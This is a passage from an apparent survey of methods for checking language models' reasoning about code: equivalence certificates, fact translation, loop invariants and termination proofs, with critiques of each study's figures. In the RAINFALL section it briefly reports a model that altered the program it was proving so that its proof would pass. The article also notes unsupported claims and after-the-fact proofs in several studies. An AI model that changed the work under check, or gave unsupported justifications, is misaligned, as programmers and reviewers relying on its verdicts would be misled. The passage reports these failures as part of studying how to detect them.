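- whether each test will pass or fail with each patch, with a trace of the code that it runs
- a test that gives different results, if the verdict is "not equivalent"
- a conclusion that follows from the definition

Their example comes from Django, a Python framework for websites. Two patches print the last two digits of a year:

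```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]     # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)        # patch 2
```

Without the form, the model reasoned that both give "76" for the year 476, which would be true with Python's built-in `format`. But the file defines its own `format`, which takes a date and crashes when given a number. With the form, the model looked up this definition and found the problem.

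On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the form raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took nearly three times as many steps. The published percentages imply that 100 pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. The form added 15 correct answers on the equivalent pairs and only three on the inequivalent ones. In 12 of the 19 remaining errors, the model judged an inequivalent pair equivalent, which is the more dangerous mistake if someone relies on the verdict to approve a patch.

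On 200 randomly chosen pairs, each a model's patch and the official fix, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 93.0%.

Ugare and Chandra's error analysis contradicts both parts of their claim that with a certificate "the agent cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". The model sometimes assumed what a function does without tracing it, or guessed from its name when the source code wasn't available. It sometimes found a real difference between the patches and wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. Ugare and Chandra scored only the final verdicts and acknowledge that some correct ones may rest on flawed reasoning, so the 93% doesn't measure how often the certificates are sound.

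Software can enforce part of the required form. In *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model submits each finding as a record, and ordinary code decides whether to accept it. The code rejects a verdict if a required analysis is missing, and it rejects approval of a patch if the model has recorded a failing test. This blocks some contradictions between reasons and verdict. He, Wang and colleagues report that their method outperformed Ugare and Chandra's on every measure they used for predicting whether a patch passes its tests.

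The code also checks that a cited file and line exist, but not that the model's claim about that line is true. For example, a record that `format` returns "76" could cite a real line and still be false.

### From an explanation to facts and rules

*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, from September 2025, goes further and translates explanations into logic. Its first test uses a simple kind of bug, reading a variable before it has a value:

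```c
1  int sum(int *a, int n) {
2      int total;
3      for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
4          total += a[i];
5      return total;
6  }
```

Suppose a model explains that `total` has no value on line 2 and that line 4 reads it. The pipeline has four steps:

1. A model searches the code and writes the explanation.
2. A second request to a model turns the explanation into a sequence of code lines, showing how the value moves between them.
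3. A third request turns this sequence into facts from a fixed vocabulary.
4. Soufflé, a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules, checks whether the facts imply the verdict.

For `sum`, leaving out the file names, the facts would be:

```
uninitialized("total", 2).
flow("total", 2, "total", 4).
uses("total", 4).
```

The rule requires a variable without a value at one point in the code, a path from there to a second point, and a use of the variable at that second point. These three facts satisfy the rule, so the verifier accepts. If the fact about the path were missing, the verifier would return "don't know".

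The pipeline checks whether the facts imply the verdict, but not whether the facts are true of the code, which the researchers leave to future work.

The pipeline ran five times on each of 20 known bugs, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. After one attempt at translation, the verifier had confirmed 18 of the 88. After five attempts, with all the resulting facts combined, it had confirmed 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. The other 52 valid explanations remained undecided.

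The verifier accepted none of the 12 invalid explanations. That is encouraging, but a verifier that accepted a fifth of all invalid explanations would still reject all 12 about 7% of the time.

#### Results on equivalence

For program equivalence, the facts describe both programs and which variables correspond. The rule requires every variable at the end of one program to have an equivalent in the other. The researchers tried 20 pairs of programs, mostly from code review questions and from C code rewritten to prevent memory errors.

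| Truth | Model's verdict | Verifier's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 2 |
| Not equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |
| Not equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |

The model was wrong on eight pairs, and the verifier caught six of these errors. One involved the `find` function. In another, a rewrite set a size field before checking whether memory allocation had succeeded, so the field differed between the two versions after a failed allocation. The model had assumed that the calling code would handle this.

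Catching six out of eight is less impressive than it sounds, because a verifier that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six. This verifier answered "equivalent" for only three pairs, all correctly, and those three are the only evidence that it can tell equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones. It treats functions with different names as different, and it rejected a `switch` statement rewritten as an equivalent chain of `if` statements.

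The equivalence test also provides little evidence about explanations. The model that writes the facts works from the code, and the verifier does not check the accompanying prose. Agreement between the verifier and the model supports the verdict, but the model's stated reasons could still be wrong.

### When the translation is wrong

The simplest translation error is an omission. It leaves a valid explanation undecided, which wastes effort but misleads nobody. The researchers often found facts missing from the translation even when the explanation contained the relevant claims. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 27 of the 88 valid explanations confirmed in one attempt, compared with 18 for the original model.

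A translation can also improve on the explanation. In the second step, the model is told that the explanation may skip details and that it should use the code to fill in missing links. An explanation that lacks a necessary step could therefore pass because the translator supplied the step, and the verifier would have confirmed a better argument than the one the programmer reads.

False facts are the most serious problem. Suppose line 2 of `sum` were `int total = 0;` and the explanation, or the translator, still claimed that `total` had no value. The three facts would be the same as before, and the verifier would accept them because it never compares them with the code. Repeated translation could make this worse. The rule requires only that a suitable chain of facts exists, so facts added by later attempts can complete a false chain but can never break one. This weakens the researchers' argument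 that the formal checks will catch inconsistencies introduced by those attempts.

Research in mathematics gives some idea of how often formal translations are wrong. *ITPEval* (2026) covers translations of theorem statements between proof systems. The target system accepted 322 translations as well formed, but an equivalence check could match only 174 (54%) of them to the reference statement. The check is limited, so some of the other 148 may be correct. Even so, acceptance by a formal tool was weak evidence that a translation kept its meaning.

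The researchers suggest closing part of the gap by extracting facts from the code with a program analysis tool such as CodeQL and comparing the model's facts with them. In the `int total = 0;` case, the extracted facts would contradict the claim that `total` has no value. This comparison doesn't check whether the model's prose was translated into facts correctly. Having the model write its reasons as a structured record from the start, as Hu and colleagues do for security reports, removes the need for translation, but then a programmer has to read the record instead of the prose. Of these two problems, loop proofs avoid the mismatch between facts and code, because the verifier checks the program itself.

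## Loop invariants that a verifier rejects

The number of times a loop runs can depend on its input, so one recorded run can't show that its result is always right. Proofs about loops use a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. A model that explains why a loop works usually relies on such a statement, even if it never calls it an invariant. If the model writes the invariant as a formula, a verifier can check it against the program.

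Invariants are easier to check than to find. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) notes that no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program and every goal, so the tools below have a model guess an invariant and a verifier check it.

### The three conditions

This loop adds up the whole numbers below `n`:

```c
int s = 0, i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    s = s + i;
    i = i + 1;
}
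```

Suppose the goal is to prove that `s >= 0` after the loop, ignoring overflow. An invariant proves the goal if it meets three conditions:

1. Entry: it is true when the program first reaches the loop.
2. Preservation: if it is true before a pass through the loop, it is still true after that pass.
3. Exit: if it is true and the loop condition is false, the goal is true.

Write P for what is known before the loop, B for the loop condition, S for the loop's body, Q for the goal and I for the invariant. The conditions are then:

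P ⇒ I

{I ∧ B} S {I}

I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q

The second line means that if I and B are true before S runs, I is true afterwards. Together the conditions prove that Q is true if the loop ends, but proving that it ends takes a separate argument.

The obvious guess for the invariant is the goal itself, `s >= 0`, but the verifier rejects it because the loop doesn't provably preserve it. It is true at entry and implies the goal at exit. To check preservation, the verifier doesn't run the program but considers every state in which `s >= 0` and `i < n`, including `s = 0` and `i = -5`, where the next pass would set `s` to -5. No real run reaches that state, because `i` starts at 0 and only grows, but the invariant doesn't constrain `i`, so the verifier can't rule the state out. Adding `i >= 0` to the invariant repairs the proof, since the sum of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative.

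### False, not inductive or too weak

A claim that meets the first two conditions is called inductive, although some papers use the word only for claims that meet all three. The table shows five candidate invariants for the loop.

| Claim | True at entry | Preserved | Gives the goal | True of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `s > 0` | no | no | yes | no |
| `s >= i` | yes | no | no | no |
| `s >= 0` | yes | no | yes | yes |
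| `i >= 0` | yes | yes | no | yes |
| `s >= 0` and `i >= 0` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The verifier rejects the first four invariants, but only the first two are false. For example, `s >= i` fails after one pass, when `s` is 0 and `i` is 1. The third is true but not inductive, and the fourth is inductive but too weak for the goal. A model that explains the loop by writing "`s` never becomes negative" is right, but its explanation is flawed as a proof because it omits a necessary step. Comparing the explanation with real runs would never reveal an error.

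A failure at entry shows that the claim is false, because the counterexample is a permitted starting state. A failure of preservation is ambiguous, because both `s >= i` and `s >= 0` fail there. *ExVerus* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with Verus, a verifier for Rust. Verus reports that the invariant is not satisfied at the end of the loop body, but this doesn't show whether the claim is too strong or too weak. In one example, Verus turned a short program into a 7,083-line query, and the solver returned "unknown".

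ExVerus has a model write a much smaller query to find values that break the invariant. A script can confirm that they do by putting them into a copy of the loop body that checks the invariant before and after. A model then judges whether a real run could reach those values. If so, the invariant is false and needs replacing; otherwise, it needs strengthening. Verus checks the final proof, so a misjudgement wastes time but can't make Verus accept a false invariant. Running the original program with the invariant inserted as an assertion would also expose many false invariants without relying on a model's judgement.

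Models seem to leave facts out of loop invariants more often than they add extra ones. *LiveFMBench* (2026) compared specifications written by models with reference versions and found that loop invariants had the largest share of errors and omissions outnumbered additions. An omission measured this way isn't always a mistake, since a different set of invariants may prove the same goal.

### Returning a counterexample to the model

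In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) connected three of OpenAI's reasoning models to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. For each condition the invariant must meet, Z3 looks for values that violate it. If none exist, the condition holds. If Z3 finds such values, they go into the next prompt, and the model has to revise its invariant to exclude them.

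In one reported example, a loop ends when `i` is greater than `size`. The model proposed the invariant `sn = i - 1`, which holds before the loop and is preserved by each iteration, but doesn't guarantee the goal when the loop ends. Z3 returned the counterexample `i = 0`, `size = -2` and `sn = -1`. These values satisfy the invariant and the exit condition, but the goal requires `sn` to be 0. The model added `i >= 1` and `i <= size + 1`, and Z3 reportedly accepted the strengthened invariant.

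The first invariant was true but too weak. If the repaired one is correct, `i` is never 0 at the top of the loop, so the counterexample shows a gap in the argument, not a bug in the program. But the repaired invariant requires both `i >= 1` and `i <= size + 1`, which imply that `size` is not negative. If the program permits a negative `size`, the invariant is false at entry. Bharti and colleagues don't print the program, so its starting conditions may exclude this.

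All three models solved all 133 programs in the benchmark. The model o1 needed one attempt per program, while o3-mini solved 95 on the first attempt and the other 38 within three rounds of feedback. The benchmark was published in 2018, so the models may have seen the programs in training.

The paper's description of the check may also be flawed, because it shows the negations of all three conditions followed by a single command to solve them. Z3 would search for values that break all three conditions at once, so it would accept an invariant that met only one of them. Even the trivial invariant "true" would pass. The counterexample in the worked example breaks only the third condition, which suggests that the real program checked the conditions separately.

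### Generation and repair by older models

Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, got much weaker results from models without reasoning training. They gave each model 50 attempts at each of 210 problems known to have a solution, and counted a problem as solved if Z3 verified at least one attempt.

| Prompt | GPT-4o (% solved) | Mistral Large (% solved) |
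|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 21 |
| With instructions | 49 | 31 |
| With similar solved problems | 76 | 73 |
| With instructions and solved problems | 78 | not tested |

The instructions, which described the three conditions and how to look for an invariant, helped, but solved examples helped more. Some of the gain from examples may come from copying, since they were the most similar problems in the same dataset. In the pair the paper prints, the two programs start in the same state and make the same updates, and their goals differ in one clause. The 78% also excludes the 53% of prompts that were too long for the model.

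Akhond and colleagues also had the models satisfy each condition separately. GPT-4o succeeded on 45% of problems for entry, 40% for exit and 15% for preservation. These numbers are surprisingly low because each condition has a trivial solution on its own. The invariant "true" satisfies entry and preservation, and the goal itself satisfies exit. The prompt asked for an "extensive" invariant, which may have discouraged such answers.

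#### Six per cent and sixteen per cent

The repair test used the first two incorrect invariants for each problem, 420 in total. GPT-4o repaired 6% when the prompt named the failed condition, and 16% when it also gave the values that violated the condition. Mistral Large repaired 4% and 7%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 78%, which allows 50 attempts per problem.

Some repairs had nothing to do with reasoning. In one, the model removed the stray word "code" in front of its formula. In another, it correctly dropped two unnecessary conditions, `j > 0` and `k > 0`, and kept the rest.

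Counterexamples often led to narrow fixes. One invariant failed for `n = -1`, so the model changed it to handle that value. The new version failed for `n = -2`, and the next for another value. Each repair handled only the latest counterexample and missed what the failing cases had in common. Eventually the model proposed its first invariant again and repeated the same repairs.

The o3-mini results look far better, with all 38 failures repaired. But the two studies used different models, problems and numbers of rounds, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning training.

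### Errors in the model's own proof

A counterexample shows that an argument fails, but not which step is wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, look for that step. In their main example, a loop runs `m` times and each pass adds or subtracts 1:

```c
int a = 0;
for (j = 1; j <= m; j++) {
    if (unknown()) a++;
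    else a--;
}
```

The goal is that `a` ends between `-m` and `m`. GPT-4o proposed the invariants that `a` is between `-(j - 1)` and `j - 1`, and that `j` is at least 1. Both are true and inductive, but too weak to prove the goal. When told only that the invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced the first one with the goal, which the loop does not preserve.

Their tool, LORIS, handles such a failure in four steps:

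1. The model writes a numbered proof of the failed condition in ordinary language.
2. A second session of the model turns each step into formulas of the form "if p, then q".
3. Z3 checks whether p follows from what is already known and whether q follows from p.
4. The model receives the failed step, with the reason, and revises its invariants.

In the example, the model stated in its proof that `j > m` when the loop ends and then substituted `j = m + 1`. Z3 rejected the step from `j > m` to `j = m + 1`, since `j` could be `m + 5`. The model then added the missing invariant, `j <= m + 1`, and the verifier Frama-C accepted the proof.

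The rejected step is unsupported, but it is true in every run because `j` is `m + 1` when this loop ends. Other steps are false. In a program with nested loops, Gemini 3 Flash had to show that `c` is not negative when the inner loop starts. It relied on `c` being 0, its value at the start of the program, although the program had since set `c` to the value of `a`.

The paper calls these proofs the model's "thinking process", but the model writes them on request, after Frama-C has rejected its invariants, so they may not reflect how it chose those invariants. If a condition really fails, no valid proof of it exists, so the model's proof must contain an error or leave something out. The method can locate bad steps but can't measure how often models reason badly when they aren't asked to prove something unprovable.

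#### How much it gains

Li and colleagues tested LORIS on 460 C programs, each with one loop, and ran each tool five times per program. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 programs at least once and succeeded in 93.1% of runs. Two earlier tools that return counterexamples, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, succeeded in 84.6% and 84.9% of runs. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, LORIS succeeded in 81.9% of runs, slightly below Clause2Inv's 82.6%.

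GPT-4.1 needed at least one round of feedback in 41.2% of its successful runs, and the other four models needed it in 47% to 66% of theirs. Some of these runs would have succeeded on a second try without any diagnosis, since GPT-4.1 solved 112 programs on the first attempt in some runs and only after feedback in others. The 140 programs that it solved after feedback but never on the first attempt in any of the five runs are stronger evidence that feedback helps. A comparison with plain retries would have shown how much the diagnosis adds.

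The translation into formulas is also imperfect. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct (83.3%). Some translations treated the program statement `x = x + 1` as an equation, which is never true. Others left out a condition stated in the prose, so Z3 rejected a sound step. Such mistakes can mislead the model, but they can't make LORIS accept a wrong invariant, because Frama-C checks the invariants against the program. In the earlier pipeline that turned explanations into facts, a mistranslation could affect the final verdict.

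#### Weakening what needed strengthening

Li and colleagues describe two kinds of failure among the unsolved programs but do not count them. In the first, the model misunderstands the program as a whole. For example, one loop has a branch that would make `y` negative, but the branch can never run because it requires `y > 10 * w` and `z >= 100 * x`. The loop keeps `z` equal to `10 * w` and `y` no greater than `100 * x`, so meeting both requirements would make `y` greater than itself. GPT-4.1 assumed that `y` could be negative, and feedback on individual steps only led it to refine its account of negative values.

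In the second kind, the model weakens the invariant after a proof fails. In one program, `k` stays at 0 if `flag` is set, and otherwise `j = 2k + 2`. The model proposed "`j = 2k + 2` or `k = 0`", which is true but not inductive. The verifier has to consider a state where `flag` is set and `j = 2k + 2`, and the next pass through the loop would break that relation. Tying each case to the value of `flag` fixes this.

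Instead, the model weakened the claim to "`j - 2k - 2` is divisible by 4", or deleted it. The original claim was true but not inductive. The weaker claim is preserved, but it no longer proves the goal. The message that preservation failed may encourage this, since it doesn't indicate whether the claim was false. *InvWeaver* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to diagnose whether the invariant is too strong or not inductive, and to name any missing fact, before proposing a new one.

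### What a timeout leaves open

If a verifier finds values that break one of the three conditions, the invariant as written doesn't prove the goal. It may still be true, unless the failure is at entry or a real run reaches those values. If the verifier rejects a condition without finding such values, the condition may still hold. Frama-C, for example, can report a failure when it runs out of time, and Li and colleagues gave it only 5 seconds for each condition in their tests.

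*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier, UAutomizer, that separates these outcomes. UAutomizer can find invariants of its own, so it could prove a true claim such as `s >= 0` by finding `i >= 0` itself. Quokka has it check in parallel whether the model's claim is always true and whether the goal follows if the claim is assumed. Each check returns "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive", and a timeout counts as inconclusive. If UAutomizer refutes the claim, the claim is false. If it refutes the goal even with the claim assumed, the program itself violates the goal.

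Most failures were timeouts. For the three best models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4), the paper lists 244 refuted claims and 1,455 cases in which at least one of the two questions timed out. Wei and colleagues read 50 of the timeouts by hand:

| What the model proposed | Cases |
|---|---|
| A false invariant | 7 |
| The goal, repeated exactly | 19 |
| Nearly the goal | 4 |
| A trivial fact, such as a simple bound | 9 |
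| A strong, useful invariant | 5 |
| A correct invariant for a program whose stated goal was false | 6 |

Only 14% of the 50 claims sampled from the timeouts were false. If the sample is typical, about 200 timeouts involved false claims. With the 244 refuted claims, false statements would account for roughly a quarter of the failures. Because the sample is small, the true share of false claims among timeouts could plausibly be between 7% and 26%.

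The most common problem was repeating the goal. As an explanation, this is circular, and it leaves the verifier with the same problem. A repeated goal can still be a valid invariant, though. In one program the goal was `y*y - 2*x + y == 0`, and the model proposed `x = y(y + 1)/2`, which is the same equation rearranged. This meets all three conditions but gives the verifier no simpler fact to work with.

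The number of timeouts also depends on the verifier's time limit. With GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 710 of its 866 programs within 500 seconds and 761 within 1,200. At most 156 of GPT-5.2's claims should therefore have remained unverified, but the paper's breakdown of failures lists 407. The breakdown may use a shorter time limit, which would make the share of refuted claims hard to compare with other studies.

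In one program, the variables `c` and `y` start at 0, and each pass through the loop adds 1 to both. One of the models, possibly GPT-5.2, proposed the invariant `c == y`. A reader can quickly see that this is true, but UAutomizer timed out trying to prove it. The loop also contains long polynomial expressions, which may have slowed the verifier. The program restricts its only input to the values 0 to 5, so six test runs would have confirmed the invariant.

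## Termination: right answers without valid proofs

Invariants don't prove that a loop ends. For that, a proof usually needs a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, define it with two conditions. Write s for the program state before a pass through the loop and s′ for the state after it. Then f is a ranking function if every pass satisfies both:

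f(s) ≥ 0

f(s) > f(s′)

The values of f have to be whole numbers or something similar. Fractions don't work, because a sequence such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... keeps decreasing forever without dropping below zero.

### Subtracting 2

In this loop, `x` can start as any whole number:

```python
while x != 0:
    x = x - 2
```

Suppose a loop subtracts 2 from `x` until `x` equals 0, and a model explains that "`x` falls on every pass, so the loop stops". The verdict is right if `x` starts at 6, because it goes to 4, 2 and 0, but wrong if `x` starts at 5, because it goes to 3, 1, -1, -3 and so on, never reaching 0.

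The explanation covers only the second condition. The first fails because the loop keeps running when `x` is negative. To prove termination from 6, the explanation must also include the fact that `x` stays even and never becomes negative. Then `x` is at least 2 whenever the loop runs, and `x` is a ranking function. An explanation that omits parity is flawed even when the verdict is right.

A claim that a loop never ends needs a different kind of proof, a non-termination witness. The simplest witness is a program state that comes back. A loop that replaces `x` with `1 - x` as long as `x >= 0` goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so it will go round that cycle forever. The loop above never repeats a state, since `x` always has a new value. Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine (2025), in *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs*, describe a witness for such cases, called a recurrent set. A set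 of states G is a (closed) recurrent set if:

1. G contains at least one state.
2. Every state in G satisfies the loop condition.
3. Every pass that starts in G ends in G.

The odd numbers meet all three conditions, because no odd number is 0 and subtracting 2 from an odd number gives another odd number. If `x` can start at 1, the program can therefore run forever. The negative numbers are a second recurrent set.

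Ben-Amram and colleagues assume integers of unlimited size, as in Python. With 32-bit integers that wrap around from the lowest value to the highest, `x = -2` would reach 0 after about two billion passes. An odd `x` would still never reach 0, because wrapping around doesn't change its parity. A complete explanation therefore depends on what kind of integers the program uses.

### Verdicts on 2,328 C programs

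Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested whether models can supply such witnesses. They used the termination tasks from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers. The tasks are 2,328 C programs averaging about 6,000 tokens, and 65.6% of them terminate on every input.

Five models had to answer "terminates", "doesn't terminate" or "unknown". With "doesn't terminate", they also had to give a witness in the form of a graph. Its edges are lines of code, some with conditions such as `x % 2 == 0`, and it must contain a cycle that the program can follow forever. UAutomizer, the verifier that Quokka used for invariants, checked each graph. The points follow the competition's rules:

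| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Doesn't terminate", correct, valid witness | +1 |
| "Doesn't terminate", correct, no valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Doesn't terminate", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

A "terminates" verdict needs no proof. Before the competition weights its categories, these verdicts account for about 79% of the available points, so a model can score well with few valid proofs. Sultan and colleagues counted an answer only if ten attempts agreed, which makes a verdict more reliable but doesn't prove that the program terminates. Under this rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 out of a possible 4,079, more than UAutomizer (3,334) but less than PROTON, the winning verifier (3,685).

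The next table gives the results for single attempts. F1 combines the share of a model's answers of one kind that are right with the share of programs of that kind that the model identifies. Its maximum is 1.

| Model | F1, "terminates" | F1, "doesn't terminate" | Correct "doesn't terminate" verdicts with a valid witness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 40.7 |
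| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27.3 |

Of every 100 programs that can run forever, GPT-5 recognised about 98 but gave a valid witness for only 41. GPT-4o's F1 score of 0.73 is below the 0.79 that a model would get in that column by always answering "terminates". GPT-4o often answered "unknown", which F1 counts as a mistake.

### Wrong reasoning or an awkward format

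An invalid witness may mean that the model didn't understand why the program runs forever, or that it understood but couldn't express the reason as a graph. Formatting errors, such as a missing field, explain none of GPT-5's failures. Sultan and colleagues put the rate of such errors at about 5% for Claude and Qwen3-32B and about 25% for CWM. The other failures were well-formed graphs that UAutomizer didn't accept.

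One of their examples shows how a model can know the reason and still get the graph wrong:

```c
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5)
        i = i + 1;
}
```

If `i` starts at -5 or below, it climbs to -5 and stays there, so the program runs forever. When CWM had to write a formula for these inputs, it correctly answered `i <= -5`. Its chain of thought followed `i` from -10 up to -5, where the increment stops, and from -3 up to 0, where the loop ends. But when it had to write a graph, one attempt drew the cycle through `i = i + 1`, which no run can follow forever because `i` would reach -5 or 0. Another attempt produced a valid graph, in which an edge for the loop's closing brace, with no source code attached, represents skipping the increment.

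A valid graph can also give too broad a condition for its cycle. In a second program, `y` starts at any value and the loop runs while `y > 0`. If `x` is negative, each pass sets `y` to `~x`, which equals `-x - 1`. CWM's graph gave `x < 0` as the condition for the cycle, but `x = -1` sets `y` to 0 and ends the loop. UAutomizer still accepted the graph because it requires only one endless run along the cycle, which `x = -2` provides.

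#### Stating the inputs as a formula

Sultan and colleagues compared the two formats on 40 short programs that can run forever. To check the formulas, people wrote down exactly which inputs make each program run forever, and the solver Z3 tested whether the model's formula was equivalent to theirs. Each model made ten attempts per program. The table gives the share of attempts that passed and the chance that at least one of three attempts would pass.

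| Model | Graph, one attempt | Graph, three attempts | Formula, one attempt | Formula, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| CWM | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

All three models did about 7 points better with the formula. With graphs, extra attempts hardly helped Claude, so its failures must be concentrated in a few programs. After three attempts, all three models stopped at 0.83, which means each failed on roughly seven of the 40 programs. If these are the same seven each time, the graph format or the validator is a likelier cause than the models' reasoning. Sultan and colleagues don't list the failures by program, so this is a guess.

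The formula is easier to give than a proof because a model can write `i <= -5` without explaining why those inputs run forever. Z3 compares the formula only with the annotators' answer, not with the program. The formula is also harder in one respect, because it must cover every input that runs forever, while a single such input is enough to justify "doesn't terminate". In a third program, any starting value of `i` from -5 to 5 moves towards 0 and stays there. CWM answered `i = 0`, which counts as wrong even though the program does run forever from 0. CWM's graph for the same program used `i == 0` and passed.

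On another 40 programs, which contain products and squares of variables, Claude's formulas passed 77% of the time. Most of the incorrect formulas either omitted a condition that the program imposes before the loop or covered only some of the inputs that make the program run forever. A formula that covers only some of these inputs is still a good reason to conclude that the program can run forever, so 77% understates how often Claude had a good reason for its verdict.

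Validity varies much less between formats than between programs. Claude's graphs, in the same format, were valid for 80% of the short programs but only 40% of all the non-terminating programs in the full benchmark. GPT-5's invalid witnesses were for programs averaging 10,356 tokens, compared with 4,874 for its valid ones. Longer code is harder to reason about, but it also needs a more complicated graph and may take the validator longer. Testing the formula on the long programs would help separate these causes, but nobody has done so.

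The true rates of valid witnesses are also probably somewhat higher than 41%, because SV-COMP accepts a witness if any one of several validators confirms it, and Sultan and colleagues used only UAutomizer.

#### Remembered verdicts

The programs and their correct verdicts are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues argue against this, partly because the models so often failed to give a valid witness. But a model that had memorised only the verdicts would also give right answers without valid witnesses. They also report that renaming functions and variables didn't hurt performance, but according to their appendix they tested this on a smaller Python benchmark, not the C programs. The formulas are better evidence against memorisation because no published list of them exists, but they cover only short programs.

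### A timeout as evidence

That smaller benchmark, HaltEval-prelim, comes from *CWM* and requires much weaker evidence. It has 230 Python programs translated from C, half of which terminate. If a model answers that a program doesn't terminate, it must name an input, and the answer counts if the program is still running on that input after 5 seconds. CWM and Qwen3-32B both scored 0.94 with reasoning. Without reasoning, CWM scored 0.37, worse than always answering "terminates".

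Because of the 5-second limit, a model can get credit for a right verdict with a wrong reason. For the loop that subtracts 2, a model could name the input 10^12. The answer would count because the program would still be running after 5 seconds, but 10^12 is even, so the loop would end after 500 billion passes. A wrong verdict would still fail, because the benchmark also checks the verdict against the known answer.

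### Proving that a loop does end

Since SV-COMP doesn't require a proof for a "terminates" verdict, the results of Sultan and colleagues can't show whether models have valid reasons for it. Li and colleagues tested this with a tool called RAINFALL on 358 C programs, each of which has one loop and terminates. A model that always answered "terminates" would be right every time, so the test measures only whether a model can prove termination.

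One of their examples is a loop where the obvious explanation is false:

```c
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

The loop always ends if overflow is ignored, but `x` doesn't fall on every pass. If `x` starts at 3 and `y` at -2, `x` takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0. The loop has no ranking function of the form ax + by + c. Such a function would have to fall on every pass, and it changes by b − ay. If a isn't 0, that change is positive for some `y`, so the function rises. If a is 0, the function falls only when b is negative, and then it drops below zero once `y` is large enough, while the loop may still be running.

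The proof needs two quantities in turn. While `y` is 0 or less, `-y` falls on every pass, and once `y` is positive, `x` falls. Li and colleagues call such a pair a two-phase ranking function.

#### Three checks

RAINFALL leaves four gaps in the program, and the model fills them with code that records the ranking function before and after each pass and with assertions about it. Three checks follow:

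1. A script compares the program with the original, in case the model changed it. In one example, the model replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, which makes `x` a valid ranking function for the wrong program.
2. A script checks that the assertions cover everything the proof needs. In another example, the model proposed the right pair but never asserted that `x` falls in the second phase. A loop in which `x` grows forever would satisfy the same assertions.
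3. UAutomizer checks that the assertions are true in every run.

A rejected answer goes back to the model with the reason, for up to six requests in total.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of the 358 programs (93%), 302 of them on the first request. On a subset of 170 programs, DeepSeek proved 161, GPT-5.5 163, Claude Opus 4.7 160, MiniMax V2.7 156 and Qwen-Plus 3.6 138.

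These rates are far above the 41% for GPT-5's witnesses, but the tasks are very different, since RAINFALL's programs have a single loop and the model gets feedback. The first-request rate of 84% is close to the 80% that Claude reached with graphs on short programs. So on short code, models can often give a valid proof of either termination or non-termination.

The format also affected the results here. In one variant, the model only had to name the ranking function, and the tool wrote the assertions. This variant proved termination for 312 programs at the first request, ten more than the full version, but after further requests its total was 326 and the full version's was 333. Li and colleagues suggest that the variant's early lead may come from benchmark programs in the training data.

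#### What went wrong

On the 170 programs, the first check found 3 errors, the second 16 and the third 5. Two thirds of the detected errors were incomplete sets of conditions or records, and only 5 were false assertions. Some of the 16 may be mistakes in filling the gaps, since the second check also covers how the model stores the old and new values.

A false assertion can be close to a correct proof. For the loop above, one attempt used `x - 2` in place of `x` for the second phase. UAutomizer rejected it with the counterexample `x = 1`, `y = 1`, where both quantities are -1 while the loop is still running. But `x - 2` decreases during that phase and can't go below -1 while the loop runs, so the argument works if the lower limit is -1 instead of 0, and a programmer would probably accept it.

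The three checks can't have recorded every failed attempt. DeepSeek failed on 25 of the 170 programs at the first request alone, but the checks list only 24 errors over all requests. In the remaining failures, UAutomizer presumably ran out of time or couldn't decide, as with most of the rejected invariants in Quokka.

Li and colleagues read the nine programs that RAINFALL never proved. Five involve remainders or multiplication, and UAutomizer could not verify any of DeepSeek's ranking functions for them within its 60-second limit. With 600 seconds, it verified three, so some of DeepSeek's valid proofs had first been counted as failures. For three other programs, DeepSeek's functions had separate cases over large ranges of numbers, and UAutomizer could not verify them even in 600 seconds. GPT-5.5 found functions for these programs that UAutomizer could verify within 60 seconds. For the ninth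 program, DeepSeek used up all its attempts, and UAutomizer could not verify the last one in 600 seconds, so it is unclear whether that function is a valid ranking function.

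## Training on recorded program runs

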